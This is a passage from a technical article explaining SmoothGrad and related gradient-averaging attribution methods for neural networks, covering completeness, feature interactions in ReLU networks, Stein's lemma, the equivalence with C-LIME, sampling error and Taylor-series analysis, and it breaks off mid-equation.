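# SmoothGrad and expected gradients: what averaged gradients reveal about feature interactions, and how far they can be trusted

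## What does a gradient say about a prediction, and what is a feature interaction?

SmoothGrad and expected gradients are feature attribution methods. Given a trained neural network and one input, they return a score for each input feature, meant to measure how much that feature mattered to the network's prediction. Both methods compute these scores by averaging gradients, which are slopes of the model's output. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, and expected gradients averages over points on lines between the input and a set of background examples. Developers use scores like these to debug models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also imagine a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

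The model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number, usually the score for one class (such as "gazelle"). The features $x_i$ might be pixel values, words in numerical form, or columns of a table. An attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$ that gives each feature a score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many vectors would fit, because there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction. Every method therefore adds some idea of what it means for a feature to matter. The oldest such idea for deep image networks is the slope of $f$.

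### Scores from slopes

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score for an image is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's weight is a sensible measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. The vector of these derivatives, evaluated at the image, is the gradient map, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute. To display it, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

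The maps do contain information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues fed them into a colour segmentation routine and entered the result in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where it reached a 46.4% error rate. The winner reached 29.9%, but with training on object locations, which the gradient maps never had. (Some of the credit belongs to the segmentation step.)

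A slope measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, which differs from how much the pixel contributed. In the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, feature 1 has the larger slope at every input, even where $x_1 = 0$ and it adds nothing to the output. For this reason, people who debug linear models usually look at coefficient times value. The analogue for a network is gradient times input, which multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its feature. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation to the change in output if the input went to zero. The product therefore implicitly compares each feature with zero, which can give odd results. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, gradient times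 input is exactly zero for the ball's pixels, whatever the network computes from them.

Both kinds of score have two weaknesses. One is saturation, where a feature can matter a great deal and still have zero slope at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the derivative is 0, and so is the derivative times the input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a version with two inputs, which can be written as $y = 1 - \max(0, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$. At $i_1 = i_2 = 1$ both slopes are zero. Deleting one input at a time does no better, because $y$ stays at 1 as long as the other input remains and falls to 0 only when both are deleted.

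The other weakness is that gradients fluctuate. Smilkov and colleagues added one sample of Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 0.01, to an image and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy. The two images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the partial derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed significantly, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the map. This demonstration covers only one pixel of one image. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that meaningless small-scale variation might cause the speckle in gradient maps, but left open the possibility that the speckle accurately reflects how the network decides.

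But a feature's score can easily jump suddenly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit that computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. Gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0 just below $x = 10$ and a score of $10 + \varepsilon$ at $x = 10 + \varepsilon$, where the output is only $\varepsilon$.

### Baselines and completeness

The saturation example depends on a comparison, since the feature "raised the output from 0 to 1" only relative to $x = 0$. Such a reference input is called a baseline, written $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by arguing that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the cause's absence. For images, they suggest a black image.

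Once a baseline is chosen, the scores have a natural total to add up to, $f(x) - f(x')$. A method satisfies completeness if its scores always have this sum. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving meaning to the size and sign of attributions. A score of $-4$ can then mean that the feature accounts for a fall of 4 in the output. Without completeness, the score could only be ranked against those of other features.

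In a linear model, each feature's score should be its coefficient times its change from the baseline. For $f(x) = 2 + 3x_1 - x_2$, the output is 9 at the input $(4, 5)$ and 4 at the baseline $(1, 1)$, a difference of 5. The scores are $3 \times 3 = 9$ for the first feature and $-1 \times 4 = -4$ for the second, which add up to 5. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the scores are 12 and $-5$, which add up to the new difference of 7. These scores also equal gradient times input, because the baseline is zero.

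Outside linear models, gradient times input is generally not complete, as the jump at $x = 10$ showed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that it is complete only when $f$ is linear, which is slightly too strict. It is also complete at almost every input for a network built from units that output $\max(0, z)$, with no constant terms, because the network's output there equals the gradient times the input. When completeness fails in networks of these units, the cause is constant terms such as the $-10$ above.

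Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. In the linear example the division was obvious because each feature had its own term. It is not obvious when a term depends on two features at once.

### Two definitions of interaction

Two features interact if the model's dependence on the pair cannot be split into a part that involves only one and a part that involves only the other. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) bases a statistical test on this idea, using a statistic that is zero when the split works and grows with the strength of the interaction. The two common ways to measure an interaction for a single prediction can disagree.

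One definition of a feature interaction is the mixed derivative, $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$, evaluated at the input. It measures how fast the slope in $x_1$ changes as $x_2$ changes. If $f$ is a sum $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, the slope in $x_1$ does not depend on $x_2$, so the mixed derivative is zero. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition. The mixed derivatives for pairs of features are the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. An older version squares these entries and averages them over the data. Torop and colleagues do neither because they want a local quantity that keeps its sign.

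The alternative uses a baseline. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the model as a Taylor series around the baseline and sort the terms by which features appear in them. Terms with a single feature make up that feature's independent effect. The terms that contain exactly the features in some larger set make up the joint effect of that set. Their toy example is a classifier that recognises study rooms from objects that are present (1) or absent (0):

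$$f = 3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}.$$

With all three objects present and an empty room as the baseline, the output is 5. The book's independent effect is 3, and the joint effect of the desk, lamp and book is 2. Removing any one of the three objects eliminates the joint effect.

Deng and colleagues prove that the joint effect equals a quantity from cooperative game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which requires no derivatives. One switches features between their actual and baseline values and takes differences. For two features with baseline values $b_1$ and $b_2$ and no others in play, it is

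$$f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, b_2) - f(b_1, x_2) + f(b_1, b_2).$$

For smooth functions of two features, this expression equals the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle between baseline and input. The joint effect therefore depends on the baseline, whereas the mixed derivative is evaluated at a single point. For example, the function $x_1 x_2$ has mixed derivative 1 everywhere, but its joint effect at the input $(1, 1)$ is 1 with baseline $(0, 0)$ and 0 with baseline $(1, 0)$, because only one feature differs from the latter baseline.

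The study room also shows how gradient times input handles a joint effect. Differentiating the formula as a polynomial at $(1, 1, 1)$ gives the book a score of $3 + 2 = 5$, and the desk and lamp 2 each. The scores add up to 9 for an output of 5 because each of the three objects gets the full joint effect. Deng and colleagues state a theorem that gradient times input passes on only an independent effect. This is true if the gradient is taken at the baseline, but in practice people take it at the input, where it includes the joint effect.

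### Interactions in a piecewise linear network

Many image networks, including the ResNet and VGG families, are ReLU networks, whose units output $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit is either off, with slope 0, or on, with slope 1. As long as no unit switches, every step in the network is linear, so the whole network is linear. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions with flat sides (convex polytopes), and the network is a different linear function in each. Inside a region, every second derivative is zero. On a boundary, the gradient jumps and the second derivative does not exist, but boundaries have no volume, so a typical input never lies on one.

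By the mixed derivative, then, a ReLU network has no interactions at almost any input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, draw the practical conclusion that methods based on the Hessian fail to detect any interaction in these networks. (This concerns the raw class score. Torop and colleagues note that probabilities computed from the scores do have higher derivatives.) Yet ReLU networks obviously combine features. Compare two small functions:

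$$x_1 x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The product is the simplest smooth interaction, and the thresholded sum is a single ReLU unit. On inputs of 0 and 1, both compute logical AND.

| | x₁·x₂ | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Gradient map at (1,1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input at (1,1) | (1, 1), sum 2 | (1, 1), sum 2 |
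| Gradient map at (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
| Mixed derivative at (1,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Joint effect at (1,1), baseline (0,0) | 1 | 1 |

Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 leaves the thresholded sum at 0 when $x_2 = 0$, but increases it by 1 when $x_2 = 1$. The features therefore interact by any reasonable standard. The interaction comes entirely from the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, where the slope in $x_1$ jumps from 0 to 1. A derivative at $(1, 1)$ can't detect this jump because the point is not on the line, but the switching formula can because it compares points on both sides.

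Taken literally, the Taylor series has the same problem. Every derivative of the thresholded sum is zero around $(0, 0)$, so the series equals 0 everywhere. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the expansion does not apply to ReLU networks, and instead consider networks with softplus units, a smooth approximation to ReLU. For the thresholded sum, it is safer to take "joint effect" to mean the result of the switching formula.

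Saturation is the same phenomenon with the sign reversed. The two-input example of Shrikumar and colleagues equals $i_1 + i_2 - \max(0,\, i_1 + i_2 - 1)$. At $(1, 1)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, each input has an independent effect of 1 and the pair has a joint effect of $-1$. The gradient map is zero there because the slope of the max term cancels the slope of the sum.

A method that satisfies completeness can also miss an interaction when effects cancel. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on exclusive or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. With both features on, each has an independent effect of $+1$ and the pair has a joint effect of $-2$, for an output of 0. If the scores must sum to 0 and the features must be treated equally, both scores are 0, the same as when both features are off. In their network, integrated gradients, the single-baseline method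 that expected gradients extends, gave identical attributions whether both features were on or both were off. They also examined the sentence "this movie was not bad", which one language model rated positive with 98.2% confidence. In that model, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" is a negative word.

With $d$ features, a model can have $2^d - 1$ separate effects, one for every non-empty set of features. For ten features that is 1,023 effects, but an attribution has only ten numbers to represent them, one per feature. What happens to the joint effects?

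## How does SmoothGrad work, and what quantity does it estimate?

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad as a remedy for fluctuating gradients. If the slope at one exact input is partly an accident of where that input lies, an average of slopes over nearby inputs should be more informative. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so SmoothGrad estimates it from random samples:

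1. Draw $n$ noise vectors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$, whose entries are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Add each noise vector to the input $x$, which produces $n$ noisy copies.
3. Compute the gradient map at each copy, keeping the signs.
4. Average the $n$ maps, feature by feature.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

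The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of samples $n$. For images, Smilkov and colleagues express $\sigma$ as a percentage of the range of pixel values, so 10% noise means $\sigma = 0.1$ if pixels run from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad requires $n$ backward passes through the network instead of one. In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns the coefficients for any $\sigma$ and $n$.

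### The original experiments

Smilkov and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To choose the noise level, they compared maps of five gazelle photographs, using 50 samples for each map. Noise of 10% to 20% seemed to keep the maps sharp while preserving the structure of the image, although the best level varied between images. They saw little change when they used more than 50 samples.

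They then inspected a random sample of 200 images. SmoothGrad highlighted the object rather than the background more consistently than plain gradients or integrated gradients did. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but failed on some images, especially ones with uniform backgrounds. SmoothGrad helped most on those images. For images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's, and SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best.

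Smilkov and colleagues made all of these comparisons by eye and stated that there was "no ground truth" to measure the maps against. This limits what the experiments can establish, because a map that lines up with the gazelle matches what a person would look at, which may not be what the network used. If the network had relied on the grass, a good map would highlight the grass. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledged that averaging might sharpen maps for reasons unrelated to fluctuating gradients, for example because noise affects some textures more than others.

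In another experiment, adding noise to the training images also made the gradient maps cleaner. Using both training noise and SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than using either alone or neither. But training with noise produces a different network, so its cleaner maps are not evidence of how the original network made its decisions.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Noisy copies suggest a second function, the average output of the model around $x$:

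$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x + \varepsilon)], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

This is a blurred version of the model. Its value at each input is a weighted average of the model's values around that input, with Gaussian weights that shrink with distance. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved that SmoothGrad, in the limit of many samples, is the ordinary gradient of this function:

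$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)] = \nabla f_\sigma(x).$$

With the $n$ noise vectors held fixed, the average output $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x + \varepsilon_i)$ is an ordinary function of $x$. Its gradient is exactly what SmoothGrad returns, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. As $n$ grows, this function approaches $f_\sigma$ and its gradient approaches $\nabla f_\sigma$. The convergence of the gradient holds for a ReLU network, which is continuous and has bounded slopes, but fails for a model with jumps. For example, a step function that switches from 0 to 1 has slope 0 everywhere except at the jump, where its slope is undefined. SmoothGrad therefore gives it a score of 0, even though the smoothed step has a positive slope.

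Blurring changes both the output and the gradient of the thresholded sum $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At $(0.4, 0.4)$, the network's output is 0 and its gradient is $(0, 0)$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the noise in $x_1 + x_2$ has standard deviation $0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$, so about 24% of the noisy copies land above the threshold, where both slopes are 1. SmoothGrad therefore converges to $(0.24, 0.24)$, which is the gradient of the blurred model. The blurred model's output at this point is about 0.04.

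By this identity, SmoothGrad is the gradient of the blurred model $f_\sigma$, apart from sampling error. Whether it describes $f$ depends on how closely the two functions agree near the input. The blurred model is infinitely differentiable, as Torop and colleagues point out, so it can have mixed derivatives at inputs where the ReLU network has none. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows that if the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$, the gradient of $f_\sigma$ changes by at most $L/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

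This kind of blurring is called a convolution. *AdaptGrad* (2024) applies it to the gradient instead of the model, which gives the same result because one can differentiate before or after averaging. The Gaussian blur in photo editors is the same operation in two dimensions. SmoothGrad blurs the model over the space of all possible images, which has one dimension for every pixel value, rather than blurring a heat map across neighbouring pixels. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual size for Inception v3, is a single point in a space of 268,203 dimensions.

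Torop and colleagues explain that when $d$ is large, Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The noisy copies therefore lie near the surface of a sphere around the input, and hardly any are close to the input itself. At 10% noise, each copy is about a tenth as far from the original as an all-black image is from an all-white one.

### Absolute values before or after averaging

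The identity holds for signed gradients, whose average measures the function's overall trend around the input. Taking absolute values before averaging instead measures how steep the function typically is there, whatever the direction. For $f(x) = |x|$ at $x = 0$, the slope is $+1$ at half the noisy copies and $-1$ at the other half. The signed average is 0, which is the slope of the blurred function at that point, and the average of the absolute values is 1.

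With two or more features, averages of absolute slopes need not be the gradient of any function. For $f = x_1 x_2$, the absolute slopes are $|x_2|$ and $|x_1|$. Their averages over the noise are $h(x_2)$ and $h(x_1)$, where $h(t) = \mathbb{E}\,|t + \varepsilon|$. If these averages were the slopes of some smooth function, the derivative of the first with respect to $x_2$ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to $x_1$, because the order of differentiation does not matter. But these derivatives are $h'(x_2)$ and $h'(x_1)$, which differ unless $x_1 = x_2$.

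Squaring the gradients breaks the identity in the same way. VarGrad reports the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies, so unlike SmoothGrad it does not estimate the gradient of a smoothed model, although Sarpong and Commey describe both methods as doing so.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values matters in practice because displayed maps often use absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. On MNIST the digits are always white, so a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class. Their formula averages signed gradients, so any absolute value should be taken after averaging. Averaging maps like those Simonyan and colleagues displayed, which already contain absolute values, is a different method,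 even if it is also called SmoothGrad.

### The best linear fit under noise

A second reading of SmoothGrad comes from Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables. In words, the average slope of a function under Gaussian noise equals the covariance between the noise and the function's output, divided by the variance of the noise. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\varepsilon\, f(x + \varepsilon)].$$

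In one dimension the proof is an integration by parts. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $p'(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\, p(\varepsilon)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\int f'(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = -\int f(x+\varepsilon)\,p'(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int \varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

The boundary terms vanish because the density falls off much faster than $f$ can grow. Torop and colleagues state the lemma for functions that have a derivative almost everywhere. That condition is slightly too weak, since the lemma fails for the step function, which meets it. The lemma does hold for ReLU networks.

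The right-hand side contains no gradients, so one can estimate SmoothGrad without access to the model's internals by feeding the model noisy inputs and recording its outputs.

It also has the form of a regression coefficient. Suppose one wants the linear function $b + w \cdot \varepsilon$ that best predicts the model's output on noisy copies of $x$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[(f(x + \varepsilon) - b - w \cdot \varepsilon)^2\big].$$

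Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, because the noise has mean zero. Doing the same for $w$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)] = \sigma^2 w$, because the entries of the noise are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ and applying Stein's lemma,

$$b = f_\sigma(x), \qquad w = \nabla f_\sigma(x).$$

The best linear fit to the original model under this noise has the SmoothGrad scores as its slopes and the blurred model's output at $x$ as its constant. This fit is therefore the tangent plane to the blurred model at $x$.

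SmoothGrad is connected to LIME, a method that explains a prediction by perturbing the input, observing the outputs and fitting a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, defined a variant for continuous features called C-LIME. It draws Gaussian perturbations, weights them equally and fits a linear model with no penalty for complexity. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same scores for any Gaussian noise with an invertible covariance matrix, including noise correlated between features. *GLIME* (2023) derives the equivalence for independent noise and adds that the scores tend to the plain gradient as $\sigma$ goes to 0.

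The result does not extend to LIME as most people run it. Standard LIME weights samples by their distance from the input, can restrict the explanation to a few features and, by default, bins feature values before fitting, and each of these choices can change the explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the equivalence on one simulated dataset and two real ones, about bankruptcies of Polish companies and purchases by online shoppers. The average difference between the two methods' scores shrank as the number of perturbations grew, and the methods agreed from about 100 perturbations. The networks were small, with 10 units per hidden layer and at most 15 input features. On an image, 100 perturbations would be too few for C-LIME, because a linear fit with a constant and a slope for each of $d$ features needs at least $d + 1$ outputs to have a unique solution. SmoothGrad avoids this limit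 because every gradient supplies a slope for every feature. In their theoretical bounds, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy also grows faster for C-LIME, in proportion to $d \ln d$, compared with $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad.

The methods can agree even when a linear model fits poorly. For the thresholded sum at $(0.4, 0.4)$, the best fit is roughly $0.04 + 0.24\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.24\,\varepsilon_2$, which accounts for just under half of the variance in the output when $\sigma = 0.2$. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(0, 0)$, the best fit is the constant 0, which accounts for none of the variance, although the output varies with every draw of the noise. Since SmoothGrad reports the slopes without the quality of the fit, its scores alone cannot distinguish a flat function from one whose variation is entirely nonlinear. Reporting the share of variance explained would take little extra computation,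 using the outputs at the same noisy copies.

### Sampling error

With $n$ samples, the SmoothGrad map differs from $\nabla f_\sigma(x)$ by chance. For a single feature, the typical error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of that feature's slope over the noisy copies, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. In the thresholded sum at $(0.4, 0.4)$, the slope is 1 for 24% of the copies and 0 for the rest, so $s \approx 0.43$. With 50 samples, the typical error is about 0.06 on a score of 0.24.

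Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, obtain a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent values. If a feature's slope always lies in an interval of width $R$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the error is at most

$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For slopes between $-1$ and $1$, 50 samples guarantee an error below 0.38 with 95% probability, and 738 samples guarantee an error below 0.1. If the guarantee has to cover all 268,203 values of an Inception image at once, the bound for 50 samples rises to about 0.80. These are worst-case bounds, and the real error is often much smaller.

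The width $R$ depends on the network. Binder and colleagues bound it by a product of the sizes of the weights in each layer, which can be very large in a deep network. This bound is too loose to use for choosing a sample size, but it explains why 50 samples may suffice for one network and not for another. The noise level also matters, because slopes usually vary less over a smaller neighbourhood. On the bankruptcy data, Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed faster when the noise was smaller.

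A simple check is to compute the map twice with separate noise and compare the results. Binder and colleagues did this for 1,000 ImageNet images with batches of 25, 50 and 100 noisy copies. However, they averaged squared gradients and gradient times input, so their figures do not apply to SmoothGrad's signed averages. The original advice to use about 50 samples is still based on how the maps looked.

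Using more samples reduces only the random error. As *AdaptGrad* makes explicit, the noise level $\sigma$ determines the value to which the average converges. If $\sigma$ were badly chosen, a map averaged over a million samples would be a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Why the scores do not add up

SmoothGrad does not satisfy completeness. Its scores are slopes, measured in output per unit of input, and it has no baseline from which to measure a change in output. For the linear model $f(x) = 2 + 3x_1 - x_2$, SmoothGrad gives the scores 3 and $-1$ at every input, so they always sum to 2, whatever the output.

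Multiplying the scores by the feature values gives them the same units as the output, but brings back the double counting of gradient times input. For the thresholded sum at $(1, 1)$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, nearly every noisy copy is above the threshold, so smoothing barely changes the gradients and the products still add up to about 2.

Recovering a difference in outputs requires adding up slopes along a whole path. Integrating $\nabla f_\sigma$ along the line from a baseline $x'$ to $x$, and multiplying each feature's average slope by its change, gives scores that sum to $f_\sigma(x) - f_\sigma(x')$, so they are complete for the blurred model but not for the original. Smilkov and colleagues also tried a hybrid that averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input. If each copy's average slopes are multiplied by that copy's difference from a fixed baseline, its scores sum to $f(x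 + \varepsilon) - f(x')$, and the averaged scores sum to $f_\sigma(x) - f(x')$. This total differs from the actual change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$, by $f_\sigma(x) - f(x)$, the amount by which the noise shifts the average prediction.

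## Which interactions enter a SmoothGrad or VarGrad map?

An interaction can affect a SmoothGrad score in two ways. It may already be part of the gradient at the input. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the slope in $x_1$ is 3 because $x_2$ is 3. It may also enter through the averaging, if the average slope over the noisy copies differs from the slope at the input. Expanding the score in a Taylor series separates the two effects, giving the plain gradient plus corrections, each a higher derivative times a power of the noise level.

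### The series for SmoothGrad

Let $\partial_i$ stand for the derivative with respect to $x_i$. Around the input $x$, the slope in feature $i$ at a noisy copy is

$$\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon) = \partial_i f + \sum_j \partial_i\partial_j f\,\varepsilon_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \partial_i\partial_j\partial_k f\,\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k + \dots,$$

with every derivative on the right evaluated at $x$. The first sum contains the pairwise derivatives $\partial_i\partial_j f$. Averaging removes all of it, because each $\varepsilon_j$ has mean zero. In the second sum, products of two different noise entries also average to zero, because the entries are independent. Only the squares survive, and their average is $\sigma^2$. In the limit of many samples,

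$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \partial_i f + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \partial_i\partial_j\partial_j f + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\sum_{j,k} \partial_i\partial_j\partial_j\partial_k\partial_k f + \dots$$

Each later term also differentiates the slope in feature $i$ an even number of times with respect to every feature. The pairwise derivative $\partial_i\partial_j f$, the usual local measure of interaction, differentiates that slope only once with respect to $x_j$, so it doesn't appear at any noise level.

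For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the slope in $x_1$ at a noisy copy is $3 + \varepsilon_2$, which is above 3 as often as below it. The noise cancels, so the average is 3, the same as the plain gradient. Products of more features behave in the same way. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the slope in $x_1$ is $(x_2 + \varepsilon_2)(x_3 + \varepsilon_3)$, which averages to $x_2x_3$ because the two noise entries are independent. In the study-room model, $3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$, SmoothGrad therefore gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each for any $\sigma$. These are the plain gradient's scores, so SmoothGrad double counts the interaction just as the plain gradient does.

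Some interactions do change the scores. The function $x_1x_2^2$ has slope $x_2^2$ in $x_1$, and the average of $(x_2+\varepsilon_2)^2$ over the noise is $x_2^2 + \sigma^2$. At $(2, 3)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the gradient is $(9, 12)$ and SmoothGrad gives $(9.25, 12)$. The interaction raises the score of $x_1$ but not that of $x_2$, although it involves both features. The pairwise derivative at this point is 6, but it does not contribute to the change of 0.25.

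Such a change can occur without any interaction, because the sum over $j$ includes $j = i$, the feature's own third derivative. The function $x_1^3/3$ involves a single feature, and its score also rises by exactly $\sigma^2$.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) reach a related conclusion through Fourier analysis in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Around a given input, any function is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when all displacements from the input change sign, and an odd part, which changes sign with them. If the noise is symmetric and the gradients keep their signs, the average depends only on the odd part. Near $(2, 3)$ the product is $6 + 3\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. The interaction term $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ is even, so it drops out of the average. Independent noise also removes some odd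 terms, such as $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3$.

Mehrpanah and colleagues consider the loss a problem because they think an attribution should reflect a feature's total contribution. Whether the loss is a problem depends on how people read the score. At $(0, 0)$, raising $x_1$ increases $x_1x_2$ at half the noisy copies and decreases it at the other half, so an average slope of zero is correct, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores $x_1$.

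### Correlated noise

Independence between the noise entries is a choice. Torop and colleagues define SmoothGrad for Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix $C$, although most users keep the entries independent. Correlated noise might, for example, brighten or darken neighbouring pixels together. The first correction then becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} C_{jk}\,\partial_i\partial_j\partial_k f,$$

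which includes derivatives with respect to three different features. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the score of $x_1$ changes from $x_2x_3$ to $x_2x_3 + C_{23}$.

Suppose that in the study room $\sigma = 0.5$ and the noise in the desk and the lamp has a correlation of 0.8, and so a covariance of 0.2. The book's slope is 3 plus twice the product of the noisy desk and lamp values, so its score rises from 5 to 5.4. The desk and the lamp keep their scores of 2. With a correlation of $-0.8$, the book's score would be 4.6. The three-way effect is now visible, but only in the score of the book, the one object whose noise the user did not change. The sign of the effect there matches the sign of the correlation the user chose.

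Correlated noise still leaves pairwise derivatives out of the map, because each entry of the noise still has mean zero. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't bring them in either. They also cancel in Uniform Gradient, which Wang and colleagues tried and which draws copies uniformly from a neighbourhood centred on the input. Noise with a nonzero mean $\mu$ would add a term $\sum_j \mu_j\,\partial_i\partial_j f$, but the result would just be the SmoothGrad map of a different input, $x + \mu$.

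### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) give this series in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. They prove that, for large $n$, SmoothGrad is approximately the gradient plus a finite number of the corrections above, and they bound the remainder. The theorem requires the function to have enough continuous derivatives on a ball that contains all the noisy copies.

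Seo and colleagues concluded from this that "SmoothGrad does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". Smilkov and colleagues had motivated the method as smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. Seo and colleagues argued that if this were right, the series should contain a term for the smoothing effect. They found only the original gradient and higher derivatives, so they rejected the explanation.

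The theorem is sound for smooth functions, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Collecting the terms of their series that have the same power of $\sigma$ gives

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \sum_{p \ge 0} \frac{1}{p!}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)^{p} \Delta^p\,\partial_i f, \qquad \Delta = \sum_j \partial_j\partial_j.$$

This is the standard expansion of a Gaussian blur, applied to the slope $\partial_i f$. The same expansion describes how heat spreads along a rod, with $\sigma^2/2$ as time. The operator $\Delta$ adds up curvatures, so the first correction lowers the slope at its local peaks, where the curvatures are negative, and raises it at its troughs. This is the smoothing that Seo and colleagues were looking for, and it comes from the higher derivatives themselves. Their series and the blurred-model identity that Wang and colleagues proved describe the same quantity.

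A ripple shows how the terms combine. Let $f(x) = \sin(x) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sin(10x)$, a slow wave plus a fast one a tenth as high. At $x = 0$ each wave contributes a slope of 1, so the gradient is 2. (Mehrpanah and colleagues make this point in general: taking a gradient amplifies fast variation, and adding noise damps it.) With $\sigma = 0.2$, averaging multiplies the slope of the slow wave by $e^{-0.02} \approx 0.98$ and that of the fast one by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, for a SmoothGrad score of about 1.12. The series for the fast wave alone is

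$$1 - 2 + 2 - 1.33 + 0.67 - 0.27 + 0.09 - \dots$$

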